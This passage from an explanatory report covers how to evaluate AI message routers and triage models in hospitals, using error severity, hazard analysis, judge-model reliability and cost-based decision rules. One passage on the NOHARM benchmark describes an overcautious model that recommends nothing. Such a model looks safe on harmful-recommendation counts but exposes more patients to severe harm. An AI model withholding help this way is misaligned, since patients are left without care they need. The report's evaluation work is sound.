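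Other tests make the task look easier. *CP-Env* (2025) placed nine models in a simulated hospital with 24 departments, and all of them scored above 0.90 for choosing the department. *CP-Env* attributes these scores to distinctive anatomical details in the cases, which let models match words to departments. Liu and colleagues removed many hard cases by keeping only the 860 of 2,000 records that both physicians labelled identically. Nedos and colleagues used ordinary emergency patients, including ones about whom two doctors might disagree, and no model matched the physicians' choice much more than two-thirds of the time. A hospital can't infer from any of these tests how well models would handle its own messages.

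### The right department but the wrong clinic

A model may choose the right department but the wrong clinic within it. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Medical Triage under Uncertainty*, measured accuracy at both levels with 3,360 records from a Chinese medical website, covering 9 main departments and 62 sub-departments. Their system used the model DeepSeek-V3 in three separate roles, to rewrite the patient's words as a medical history, to ask questions and to choose the department. A simulated patient answered the questions from the record.

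After four rounds of questions, the system named the correct main department and sub-department for 74.2% of patients. For 15.4%, it named the right main department but the wrong sub-department, which the researchers call a low-risk error. For the remaining 10.4%, it named the wrong main department, which they call a critical error. Many of these were swaps between internal medicine and surgery, in both directions.

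The labels "low-risk" and "critical" are assumptions, since nobody followed what would have happened to the patients. They also depend on how the hospital draws its organisation chart. Neurology and nephrology both belong to internal medicine in this data set, so sending a stroke patient to the kidney clinic would be low-risk. Sending a patient with a brain haemorrhage to neurology instead of neurosurgery would be critical, because neurosurgery belongs to surgery, although a neurologist would probably recognise the problem at once. A hospital could get a better estimate by asking, for each pair of clinics, whether the receiving staff would recognise the mistake and how long the patient could safely wait. (How to turn such judgements into a scale of severity is the subject of the next section.)

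Asking questions raised this system's accuracy on sub-departments from 66.9% to 74.3%. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, however, DeepSeek-V3 became less accurate as it asked more, falling from 59.3% to 55.1% at the large hospital. Cheng and colleagues credit much of their system's improvement to the written rules they gave it for telling similar departments apart. Their evidence for this is weak. They tested the rules on 258 cases chosen because the complete system had already corrected its own first answer, so the complete system was bound to score 100%.

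### Inventing a name or giving none

Two studies of other naming tasks show more clearly how models behave when no name on a list seems to fit. In *Bridging the Domain Divide*, Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton (2026) had four open-weight models divide clinical notes into sections by giving every line a heading from a fixed list. The study used 251 general hospital notes with 51 possible headings and 100 obstetric notes with about 30. All four models sometimes made up headings, such as "substance abuse" for lines that belonged under "social history".

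| Model | Correct lines, obstetric notes | Invented headings, obstetric notes | Invented headings, general notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 0.09% | 3.50% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79% | 3.31% | 4.31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 2.15% | 3.92% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 17.64% | 22.21% |

On the obstetric notes, Qwen was clearly more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B but invented headings about one and a half times as often, just as Model A is more accurate than Model B but makes up more departments. The other two models showed no such conflict, since the most accurate of the four invented the fewest headings and the least accurate invented the most. Llama 3.3 70B invented headings nearly 40 times as often on the general notes as on the obstetric ones, so a developer can't assume that a model's rate of off-list names at one hospital will hold at another with a different directory.

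Before radiotherapy, staff outline the organs on a scan that the radiation should avoid, and every hospital names these outlines in its own way. In the other study, *Harmonizing organ-at-risk structure names using open-source large language models*, Thummerer, Maspero and colleagues (2025) asked four models to translate such names into an international standard. They told the models to answer "no match" if they found no suitable standard name. The 34,177 outlines came from two Dutch hospitals and one German one and had 1,094 different names.

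Llama 3.3 rarely answered "no match". It got 89% of the different names right, and its errors were mostly wrong organs, wrong sides of the body or confusions between singular and plural. The other three models, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, answered "no match" more often than they made any other error. For example, DeepSeek R1 failed to connect the Dutch "Sfincter" with the anal sphincter and gave no name, whereas Llama 3.3 would more often have guessed. Thummerer and colleagues consider "no match" the safer error, because a person can review an unnamed outline, while a wrong name may pass unnoticed.

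In this test, the safer kind of error came with higher accuracy. DeepSeek R1 got 98.6% of the names right, and extra training in reasoning raised Llama 3.3's accuracy to 95% while also making it more likely to abstain. But the researchers had removed every outline that the standard does not cover, so "no match" was never the correct answer. The results therefore can't show whether these models would abstain when they should, such as when a hospital's router receives a message meant for a different hospital.

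Answering "no match" is safer than inventing a department only if a clerk reads the unmatched messages. Otherwise, the patient would be left waiting in either case.

### Correct answers that count as errors

The simplest way to score a department name is to check that it exactly matches the expected one. If the directory lists "Ear, Nose and Throat" and a model answers "ENT" or "Otolaryngology", exact-match scoring records an off-list name, although a clerk would know where to send the message.

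In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support for triage*, Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025) asked three Claude models to name three specialties for each of 2,000 emergency patients. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, named "orthopedics" less often than the reference answers did and "orthopedic surgery" more often, by nearly the same amount. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also generated the reference answers, and four clinicians had checked a sample of them. Much of the apparent disagreement was therefore probably one model using two names for the same specialty. The result also depended on the scoring rule, since 79% of all the specialties the model named matched the reference, but 89% of patients had at least one match.

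Wang, Wang and colleagues had physicians judge the answers instead of using exact matching, which would have been unreliable with their list of departments. The list included both "Cardiology" and "Cardiovascular Medicine", and both "Hepatobiliary Surgery" and "Liver Surgery". It left out orthopaedics, which they tested anyway, so an exact-match program would have marked the right answer for a broken leg as off-list. GPT-4o also sometimes named departments that were not on the list, or several departments at once, even though the researchers repeated the instructions with every case.

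Synonyms distort a comparison if some models use them more than others. Karacan and colleagues' results suggest that this difference can be large. After counting the invented headings, they had GPT-4o replace each one with the closest heading on the list and scored the notes again. Qwen's share of correct obstetric lines rose from 79% to 82%, about the most it could have gained, since only 3.3% of its lines had invented headings. Mistral's share rose only from 45% to 47%, although 17.6% of its lines had invented headings. Apparently, Qwen's invented headings were mostly other names for the right section, unlike Mistral's.

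The same thing could change the choice between the two hospital routers. Suppose that 20 of Model A's 24 off-list names are "ENT" and that the hospital's staff deliver those messages without difficulty. A then has 10 serious errors instead of 30, against 8 for B, and its accuracy rises from 93% to 95%, which removes most of the case for choosing B.

Whether a synonym is harmless depends on who or what reads it. In the radiotherapy study, Llama 3.3 identified the left tear gland correctly but wrote "Lacrimal_Gland_L" where the standard has "Glnd_Lacrimal_L". The difference would not matter to a doctor, but a program that looks up outlines by name would fail to find the gland. If the hospital's software delivers messages only to exact names, all 20 "ENT" messages stay undelivered, and exact-match scoring correctly counts them as errors. A grader can also be too generous. Treating "orthopaedics"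 and "spine surgery" as the same thing would hide real errors at a hospital with separate clinics for spines and joints. The developer should find out what the delivery software does with an unfamiliar name before deciding which answers to accept.

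## How is the seriousness of an error decided?

The case for Model B depends on the judgement that a message nobody receives is worse than one a neighbouring department forwards. Other judgements are less obvious, such as whether sending a stroke patient's message to hand surgery is as bad as losing it. Hazard analysis is a method for making these judgements. Staff who know the process first list what can go wrong and trace each error to the harm it could cause. They then rate how bad and how probable the harm would be, and how likely someone is to notice the error in time.

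### From an error to a harm

Makers of medical devices analyse hazards under an international standard, ISO 14971, which van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, explains step by step. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and a *hazardous situation* is one that exposes people to it. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. Analysts can split the probability into two parts:

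P = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. Testing a model helps to estimate only P₁. To estimate P₂, the hospital has to look at what its patients write about and what its staff do with misdirected messages. (ISO (2026) has published guidance on applying the standard to machine learning, but the guidance excludes large language models, so a hospital would have to adapt the general method itself.)

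Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for teams to assess how serious possible failures are. VHA National Center for Patient Safety's *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)* (2021) describes a version for US veterans' hospitals. The team draws the process as a flow chart, lists the ways each step can fail and rates each failure from 1 to 4 for severity and for probability. A severity of 4 covers death and major permanent loss of function, while 1 means no injury and no extra care. A probability of 4 means the failure may happen several times a year, while 1 means it may happen once in 5 to 30 years. The team multiplies the two ratings to get a hazard score. It also considers whether an existing safeguard would stop the failure and whether staff would detect it. If the score is 8 or more, the team must act or write down why not.

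The example below uses the case of the patient whose right hand went numb, assuming the hospital receives 50,000 messages a year. The error rates are Model A's, and the other figures are invented.

| | Invented department name | Neighbouring clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "Hand Sensation Unit" | Epilepsy clinic |
| Errors per year | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| What happens next | Nobody receives the message | A nurse reads it and forwards it |
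| Worst plausible harm | Permanent disability from an untreated stroke | The same, if the nurse is too slow |
| Chance that one error leads to this harm | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Expected cases of this harm | 6 a year | 1 in 10 years |
| Severity rating | 4 | 4 |
| Probability rating | 4 | 1 |
| Hazard score | 16 | 4 |
| Would anyone notice in time? | Unlikely, unless the software raises an alert | Almost certainly |

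Both errors can end in the same disability, so they get the same severity rating. Their scores differ because a nurse at the epilepsy clinic will nearly always pass the message on in time. Calling one error "serious" and the other "minor" therefore combines two judgements: how bad the harm could be and how often it would follow. The second judgement can change even if the model stays the same, for instance if the epilepsy clinic starts reading its messages only once a week.

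Van Vroonhoven advises analysts to treat each possible harm as a separate risk, because a milder harm may be common enough to matter more than the worst one. The 2,000 forwarded messages also take up staff time and delay each patient by a few hours. That harm has a severity of 1 and a probability of 4, which gives it a hazard score of 4, the same as for one disabling stroke every ten years, though few people would consider the two equally bad.

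The scores produce such results because the ratings only put failures in order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but it need not be twice as bad, so multiplying the ratings has no clear meaning. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) makes this criticism of traditional FMEA, in which teams multiply ratings from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. A failure rated 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection scores 192, the same as one rated 8 for severity, 3 for probability and 8 for detection. Hazard scores are useful for deciding which errors need attention first, but choosing between two models requires actual error counts and an estimate of how much harm each error does, which the next section covers.

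The list of errors can also be incomplete. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams in England analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The teams foresaw 13 of 22 incidents that staff had reported. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The teams also rated severity much higher than the staff who reported incidents, perhaps because the teams were imagining the worst outcome while the staff had seen what happened. A hospital can guard against both problems by comparing its list with records of messages that went astray.

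### Harm from leaving something out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, created a medical test that counts errors of omission as well as commission. For a simple urinary infection, not ordering a urine test would be an error of omission, and prescribing opioids would be an error of commission. The mid-2026 version has 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, based on real consultations at Stanford in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. Each case also has ten variants with altered details that should not change the advice, such as an extra item of medical history.

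To mark the answers, the researchers needed a list of everything a model might reasonably or unreasonably recommend. They had eight language models suggest good and bad actions for each case, and physicians merged the suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions. A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, then rated the actions. Three physicians rated each action independently on a 9-point scale:

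| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving this out could cause severe harm |
| 8 | Leaving this out could cause moderate harm |
| 7 | Leaving this out could cause mild harm |
| 4–6 | Uncertain, with benefits and harms roughly balanced |
| 3 | Doing this could cause mild harm |
| 2 | Doing this could cause moderate harm |
| 1 | Doing this could cause severe harm |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise the researchers moved it down one level, to moderate.

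The main score weights actions by severity, with 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Uncertain actions get a third of a point, and a partly correct recommendation, such as the right drug at the wrong dose, gets half credit.

precision = weight of the appropriate actions recommended / weight of all listed actions recommended

recall = weight of the appropriate actions recommended / weight of all appropriate actions for the case

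F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a case has five appropriate actions with weights of 24, 8, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 35. A model that recommends only the most important action has a recall of 24/35, or 69%. A model that recommends the other four has a recall of 31%, despite covering four times as many actions. A very cautious model that recommends only one action with a weight of 1 has perfect precision, but its recall is 3% and its F1 is under 6%. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because nearby values gave almost the same ranking of models. The weights don't mean that the physicians considered a severe harm 24 times as bad as a mild one.

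The researchers' main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice to the letter could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and the share was higher among weaker models. The researchers calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

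A model that recommended nothing would match that last figure. A developer who counted only harmful recommendations would rank it safest, because it would never suggest a dangerous drug, yet it would expose more patients to severe harm than any system in the study. A cautious model that makes few recommendations can therefore be unsafe even if all of them are harmless.

NOHARM's absolute error rates are probably higher than those in ordinary use. The automatic grader often recorded an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up that a doctor might add unprompted. But doctors may not fill all the gaps. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians, who wrote better plans when they had access to GPT-5.4. The physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they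 had included all of its suggestions, their score would have been higher than both their actual score and GPT-5.4's.

### Too little urgency and too much

A model can judge a patient's case to be more urgent or less urgent than it is, and a combined count of these errors hides which patients they affect. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on 269 patient messages from 123 cases. Some cases had several messages, each adding information to the one before. The right response to each message was either to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend an ordinary appointment or recommend urgent care. The results below are for four of the models, which were given a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do.

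| Result | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | HuatuoGPT-o1 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.9% | 56.1% | 50.9% | 46.1% |
| Macro-F1 | 63.4 | 50.3 | 50.2 | 46.9 |
| Under-triage | 14.9% | 4.5% | 23.4% | 42.8% |
| Over-triage | 21.2% | 39.4% | 25.7% | 11.2% |
| Urgent cases missed | 23.5% | 9.8% | 56.9% | 37.3% |
| Other cases sent to urgent care | 8.3% | 16.5% | 0.5% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.5 and HuatuoGPT-o1, an open medical model, have almost the same macro-F1, but HuatuoGPT-o1 missed nearly six times as many urgent cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most accurate of all 11 models but missed more than twice as many urgent cases as GPT-5.5. Judging by the table's percentages, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 12 of the 51 urgent cases and needlessly sent 18 of the other 218 to urgent care, while GPT-5.5 missed 5 and needlessly sent 36. The gap is uncertain because there were so few urgent cases,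 but a developer choosing between these two models would face much the same decision as the hospital choosing between A and B.

Under-triage harms the patient by delaying care, while over-triage sends the patient on a needless trip and can also harm other people. Hua and colleagues cite research linking crowded emergency departments to delays and worse outcomes, and other research on alarm fatigue, in which staff who receive too many false alarms stop responding to real ones. Much of the over-triage in their test came from models recommending an appointment before requesting information they needed. When the right response was to request more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time on average.

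How serious an error appears also depends on how under-triage is defined. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) tested three models on triage in Nigerian primary care. Under a lenient count, which accepts any referral for an urgent case even if the model downgraded its urgency, all three handled 100% of the urgent cases safely. Under a strict count, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B still scored 100%, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 23%.

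### How far people and models agree on severity

All of these measures depend on someone's opinion of what counts as severe. NOHARM's physicians gave matching ratings for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, but the researchers counted three ratings as matching if they were no more than two points apart. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore match, even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm on NOHARM's scale. The 95.5% figure shows that the physicians agreed on what a doctor should do, but it is much weaker evidence that they agreed on the harm of not doing it. Under a stricter definition, which required at least two identical ratings and a third within one point, they agreed on 84%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ratings of severe harm are noisy, which is why they required unanimity.

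*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) takes the opposite approach to NOHARM when raters disagree. Clinicians rated the harm of wrong medical advice on a five-level World Health Organization scale, and when two of them disagreed, the researchers kept the more severe rating. If raters are split between moderate and severe, NOHARM records a moderate error and this study records a severe one. Requiring unanimity avoids exaggerating the number of severe errors, but it can overlook some that keeping the worse rating would catch. The worse rating is the better default for a message router, because missing a danger is worse than doing an extra review.

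Developers often use judge models to save experts' time, but these models may not rate severity as people do. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 25 university students and four models to score Chinese descriptions of pictures from 0 to 100. Each description contained one deliberate error about a person's age, gender, clothing type or clothing colour. The students considered gender errors the worst, followed by colour, age and clothing type. Of the models, only Doubao ranked the errors in the same order, and many of the differences between its scores were not statistically significant. The students scored descriptions with colour errors about 16 points lower than those with age errors, whereas GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored the two about equally.

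DeepSeek-V3's scores still had a correlation of 0.78 with the students' when both saw only text, so a model's scores can match human opinion fairly closely overall but be wrong for one whole category. Human rankings also vary, since participants in an earlier study of the same four errors ranked colour first. However, none of these errors could hurt anyone, and the models are old.

Newer medical studies find the same unevenness. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three judge models graded 1,200 answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on severity was 0.71 for dosage errors, 0.66 for urgency errors, and 0.31 for overconfident claims. Overall agreement was only 0.19 for errors involving high-alert medicines, the drugs most dangerous when misused.

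Nor do judge models err in a consistent direction that a developer could correct for:

- In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two judge models together rated seven facts in a sample of 20 as critical. A clinician considered only three of those seven critical and put the other four one grade lower. The main finding of the paper, that judge models overlook omissions in clinical notes, is more worrying given how many of NOHARM's severe errors were omissions.
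- *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found the opposite bias. Four judge models approved of answers more often than the stricter of two independent clinicians did, by 14 to 32 percentage points, and combining the judges did not make them more valid.
- In *PhysDox* (2026), models looked for flaws in plans for measuring people's vital signs and missed 20.2% of the fatal ones. They usually noticed that something was wrong but rated it as minor.
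- *IatroBench* (2026) measured harm from omissions. Two physicians gave identical ratings to 69% of answers, and the main judge model matched one of them equally often. But with the same instructions, Google's models gave the lowest harm ratings and Anthropic's gave the highest, so the choice of judge affects how dangerous a model appears.

NOHARM avoided much of this difficulty by having physicians rate the severity of every action in advance. The judge model then only had to decide whether an answer included each action. On that narrower task, its agreement with physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 among the physicians themselves. A hospital could similarly have its staff rate the severity of each kind of misdirected message, then use software to count how many of each kind a model produces.

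### Who should set the ratings, and when

No group knows enough to rate the errors alone. Clinicians can judge what a two-day delay would do to a stroke patient, but like the doctors at the veterans' hospital in Spokane, they may not know what happens to a message after they send it. The clerks and technicians who operate the system can better estimate how often an error would go unnoticed. The VHA National Center for Patient Safety recommends a team with at least one employee from every group involved in the process, along with someone unfamiliar with it who will ask why things are done as they are.

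That recommendation does not mention patients, who should have a say because they bear consequences that clinicians may leave out. NOHARM's physicians, for example, rated only medical harm. A patient might add the lost wages from a trip to the wrong clinic, or the chance that someone who gets no reply will give up seeking care. Under ISO 14971, senior managers must decide how much risk is acceptable and take such concerns into account.

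The team should settle its ratings before anyone sees how the models performed. Van Vroonhoven explains that manufacturers write their criteria for acceptable risk into the plan at the start so that they can evaluate the remaining risks objectively later. Otherwise, a manager who prefers Model A could see the results and then argue that off-list names are minor errors because clerks usually find undelivered messages. With the hospital's figures, that change would reduce A's serious errors from 30 to 6 and B's from 8 to 6. The models would then be equal on serious errors, and A would win on accuracy. The manager might be right about the clerks, but nobody could tell whether they would have made the same argument if A had produced fewer off-list names.

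Published error rates can depend heavily on how serious an error must be to count. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models. Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained something unsupported, but only 13.0% contained an error that could change a patient's treatment. Across the models, the first rate ranged from 73% to 100% and the second from 10% to 16%. The gap between the two rates comes largely from untraceable citations, which Allaf and Ozcan placed in their mildest category. They note that another reader might reasonably consider such citations more serious. They call the result exploratory because they devised the categories after their main analysis.

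Raters should also not know which model made an error. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), two radiologists and a trainee rated how harmful wrong answers to radiology questions would be. They did not see any model's answers or how many models had agreed. If testing turns up an error that nobody had listed, a hospital can follow the same rule by having the team rate it from a description with the model's name removed. The team would also record that it added the rating after testing began.

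## How can different errors be weighed in one decision?

Severity ratings rank a hospital's errors, but they don't show how many minor errors are worth accepting to prevent one serious error. Per thousand messages, Model B makes 22 fewer serious errors than Model A but 52 more minor ones, and someone has to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Several rules can be used to make this decision, and they can favour different models given the same test results.

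### Expected cost

One rule is to give each kind of error a cost, multiply it by the number of times the model makes that error, and add up the results:

expected cost = n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of errors of one kind and c₁ is the weight given to each, and so on for the other kinds. The hospital chooses the model with the lowest total. If a minor error has a weight of 1 and a serious error has a weight of *k*, A's total is 40 + 30*k* per thousand messages and B's is 92 + 8*k*.

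| Cost of a serious error (*k*) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 108 |
| 3 | 130 | 116 |
| 10 | 340 | 172 |

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the theory for individual predictions. A program should act on the prediction with the lowest expected cost, even if another is more likely to be true. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because the refusal annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $50 payment only if the chance is above 23%.

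Elkan also shows that multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every cost, does not change any decision. The hospital can therefore set the cost of a correct delivery at 0 and of a minor error at 1, which leaves only *k* to decide.

The costs must all be measured from the same baseline, though. Elkan found that this was not true of the costs published with a set of German loan data, which were 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. A bank that refuses a loan ends up with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals should cost the same. The published costs instead compare refusing someone who would have repaid with a repaid loan, and refusing someone who would have defaulted with no loan. A hospital would make the same mistake if it compared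 a forwarded message with prompt delivery but a lost message with the patient never having written, which would make losing a message seem almost harmless.

The main weakness of a single *k* is that it treats all serious errors as equally bad. A lost message about a repeat prescription usually matters less than one about a stroke. If A lost mostly routine messages and B lost mostly urgent ones, using the same *k* for both would overstate the harm of A's errors relative to B's. The hospital can check for this by reading the 38 messages that the two models lost or sent to the wrong place.

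### The break-even ratio

The break-even ratio is the value of *k* at which the two models cost the same:

break-even ratio = (B's minor errors − A's minor errors) / (A's serious errors − B's serious errors) = (92 − 40) / (30 − 8) ≈ 2.4

B is the better choice if a serious error is more than 2.4 times as bad as a minor one. It is easier to agree on whether the ratio is above 2.4 than on its exact value. A doctor who thinks a serious error is 50 times as bad and a clerk who thinks it is 5 times as bad should both choose B.

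Each model makes 6 serious errors by choosing a wrong valid department, so these errors add the same amount to both totals, however heavily the hospital weights them. Staff therefore only need to weigh off-list names against forwarded messages. They can skip judgements such as whether sending a stroke patient's message to hand surgery is as bad as losing it.

In the hazard analysis, which used invented risks, an undelivered message had a 1 in 200 chance of leading to permanent disability, and a forwarded one had a 1 in 20,000 chance. At those rates, A's 22 extra serious errors per thousand messages would cause about 0.11 disabilities. B's 52 extra minor errors would cause about 0.003, plus 52 delays of a few hours. If those are the only harms that count, A is the better choice only for someone who thinks about 480 such delays are worse than one permanent disability.

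The break-even ratio applies only to the mix of messages in the test. In that test, 200 of the 1,000 messages described several complaints. Suppose A made 24 of its serious errors on those 200 messages and 6 on the other 800, while B made 4 on each group. If each model's error rates within the two groups stay the same, other hospitals would get very different ratios:

| Messages with several complaints | A's extra serious errors per 1,000 | B's extra minor errors per 1,000 | Break-even ratio |
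|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 72.5 | 29 |
| 5% | 7.4 | 67.4 | 9.1 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 62.3 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 22.0 | 52.0 | 2.4 |
| 35% | 36.6 | 36.6 | 1.0 |

At 35%, the models are equally accurate, so B is better if a serious error is even slightly worse than a minor one. At a hospital where every message describes one complaint, the clerk who put the ratio at 5 should choose A, and the doctor who put it at 50 should still choose B. Elkan's formula for correcting a program's probability estimates when one type of case becomes more common relies on a similar assumption, that the cases within each type stay the same. They may change if, for example, patients at the new hospital write longer messages.

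### Decision curves

Doctors face the same kind of choice when they compare tests for a disease. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) give the example of a new test that is better than the old one at clearing healthy people but worse at finding sick ones. Whether to adopt it depends on how bad it is to miss a case compared with treating someone unnecessarily.

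Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), gets this ratio from a question that patients can answer: how high would your risk of cancer have to be before you agreed to a biopsy? Suppose a man answers 20%. At exactly that risk he is undecided, so for him a 20% chance of finding a cancer balances an 80% chance of an unnecessary biopsy. He therefore considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If *t* is the threshold he chose and *n* is the number of patients, then:

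net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

True positives are sick people the test flags, and false positives are healthy people it flags. Researchers plot the net benefit for many values of *t* and compare the curve with those for treating everyone and treating no one.

The method needs only a range of reasonable thresholds. *Decision curve analysis revisited* points out that the ratio is subjective and differs between doctors and between patients. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* adds that the underlying profits and losses are usually impossible to measure. Vickers and colleagues studied 740 men who had biopsies, 192 of whom had cancer. They estimated that most men would choose a threshold between 10% and 40%. Throughout that range, using a statistical model to select men for biopsy had a higher net benefit than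 a biopsy for everyone or for no one, so the men would not have needed to agree on a threshold.

The same calculation works for two of the models in CARE-BENCH. GPT-5.5 missed 5 of the 51 urgent cases and needlessly sent 36 of the 218 others to urgent care, while Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 12 and needlessly sent 18. The table gives the net benefit per hundred messages, with the best result in each row in bold.

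| Risk at which urgent care is worthwhile | Harm of a missed case, relative to a needless trip | Send everyone | GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 times | **17.3** | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| 10% | 9 times | 10.0 | **15.6** | 13.8 |
| 20% | 4 times | −1.3 | **13.8** | 12.8 |
| 40% | 1.5 times | −35.1 | 8.2 | **10.0** |

GPT-5.5 is the best choice if a missed urgent case is between about 2.6 and 36 times as bad as a needless trip. Below that range, Claude Haiku 4.5 is better, and above it the clinic would do better to send everyone to urgent care without using either model.

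Decision curves are designed for yes-or-no decisions, whereas a message router can be right, slightly wrong or seriously wrong. For A and B, the equivalent is a graph of expected loss against *k*, on which the two models' lines cross at 2.4. As with the severity ratings, the hospital should choose the range of *k* before it sees the results. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* set its range in advance for a program that looks for cancer in cell samples. The range, thresholds of 5% to 30%, covers people who consider a missed cancer from 19 to 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary further check.

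### Limits on serious errors

Some people would rather not trade lost messages against delays at all. They can set a hard limit on the rate of serious errors, reject every model that exceeds it, and take the most accurate of the rest. In symbols, the hospital chooses the model with the highest accuracy among those for which

serious errors / messages ≤ r

where *r* is the limit. If *r* is 10 per thousand, A fails with 30 and B passes with 8. The rule is easy to explain, and it guarantees that no gain in convenience can justify a model that loses too many messages.

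Its problems are easier to see with more models to choose from. Suppose the hospital also tests C and D:

| Model | Right | Minor errors | Serious errors | Cost if *k* = 5 | Cost if *k* = 10 | Cost if *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 930 | 40 | 30 | 190 | 340 | 640 |
| B | 900 | 92 | 8 | 132 | 172 | 252 |
| C | 955 | 34 | 11 | 89 | 144 | 254 |
| D | 880 | 118 | 2 | 128 | 138 | 158 |

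With a limit of 10 serious errors, the hospital would reject C, which makes 11. It would then choose B over D for being more accurate, although B makes four times as many serious errors. Yet B does not have the lowest expected cost at any value of *k*. C does when *k* is below about 9.3, and D does above that. Under the limit, a model with 11 serious errors is rejected and one with 10 is not, although that difference could easily be due to chance, while the difference between 2 and 8 has no effect.

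If the limit were 1 per thousand, no model would pass. The hospital might then have clerks continue sorting messages, or have a model suggest a department for a clerk to confirm. Raising the limit until a model passes would defeat its purpose. A limit can also be too strict. If the clerks lose 15 messages per thousand, rejecting D for losing 2 would leave patients worse off. The current process's error rate is therefore a sensible starting point for the limit.

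A stricter rule is to choose the model with the fewest serious errors and use minor errors only to break ties. Under this rule, the hospital would choose B over A, and D out of all four. This is the same as making *k* infinitely large, so a model that lost one message and sent 900 to neighbouring departments would rank above D. Ties are rare in a large test, so minor errors would hardly ever count.

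Treating similar numbers of serious errors as ties can create a different problem by leaving no overall winner. Suppose the hospital treats any two counts within 3 of each other as a tie and then chooses the more accurate model. Three models make 8, 10 and 12 serious errors, and the ones with more serious errors are more accurate. The model with 12 beats the model with 10, which beats the model with 8, because accuracy breaks both ties. But the model with 8 beats the model with 12 because their counts are too far apart to tie, so every model loses to one of the others.

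Pareto comparison avoids weighing the errors against each other. The hospital drops a model only if another is at least as good on every type of error and better on at least one. C makes fewer minor errors and fewer serious errors than A, so the hospital can drop A whatever the value of *k*. B, C and D remain. Elkan applies the same logic to individual decisions, arguing that there is no reason to take an option that is at least as bad as another whatever the truth turns out to be.

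This makes Pareto comparison a good first step, but it often leaves several models. If A and B were the only candidates, both would stay. The comparison also eliminates fewer models as the hospital counts more kinds of error separately. In the medical test by Wang, Tang and colleagues, no model came first in all 26 departments, so a comparison by department would have left at least one rival to the overall leader.

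### Rules that look at the worst outcomes

Investors often compare funds that have similar average returns but different risks of a heavy loss. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) applied methods from finance to choosing a language model. They scored every output (higher is better) and compared the full spread of each model's scores instead of only the average.

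One of these methods, *tail value at risk*, is the average score of the worst outputs. For the worst share *p*, it is:

TVaR(p) = (1/p) × ∫₀ᵖ q(u) du

Here q(u) is the score that a share *u* of the outputs fall at or below. Suppose a correct delivery scores 0, a minor error −1 and a serious error −10. Then the results for A and B are:

| Messages included | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 0.5% (5 messages) | −10 | −10 |
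| Worst 1% (10 messages) | −10 | −8.2 |
| Worst 3% (30 messages) | −10 | −3.4 |
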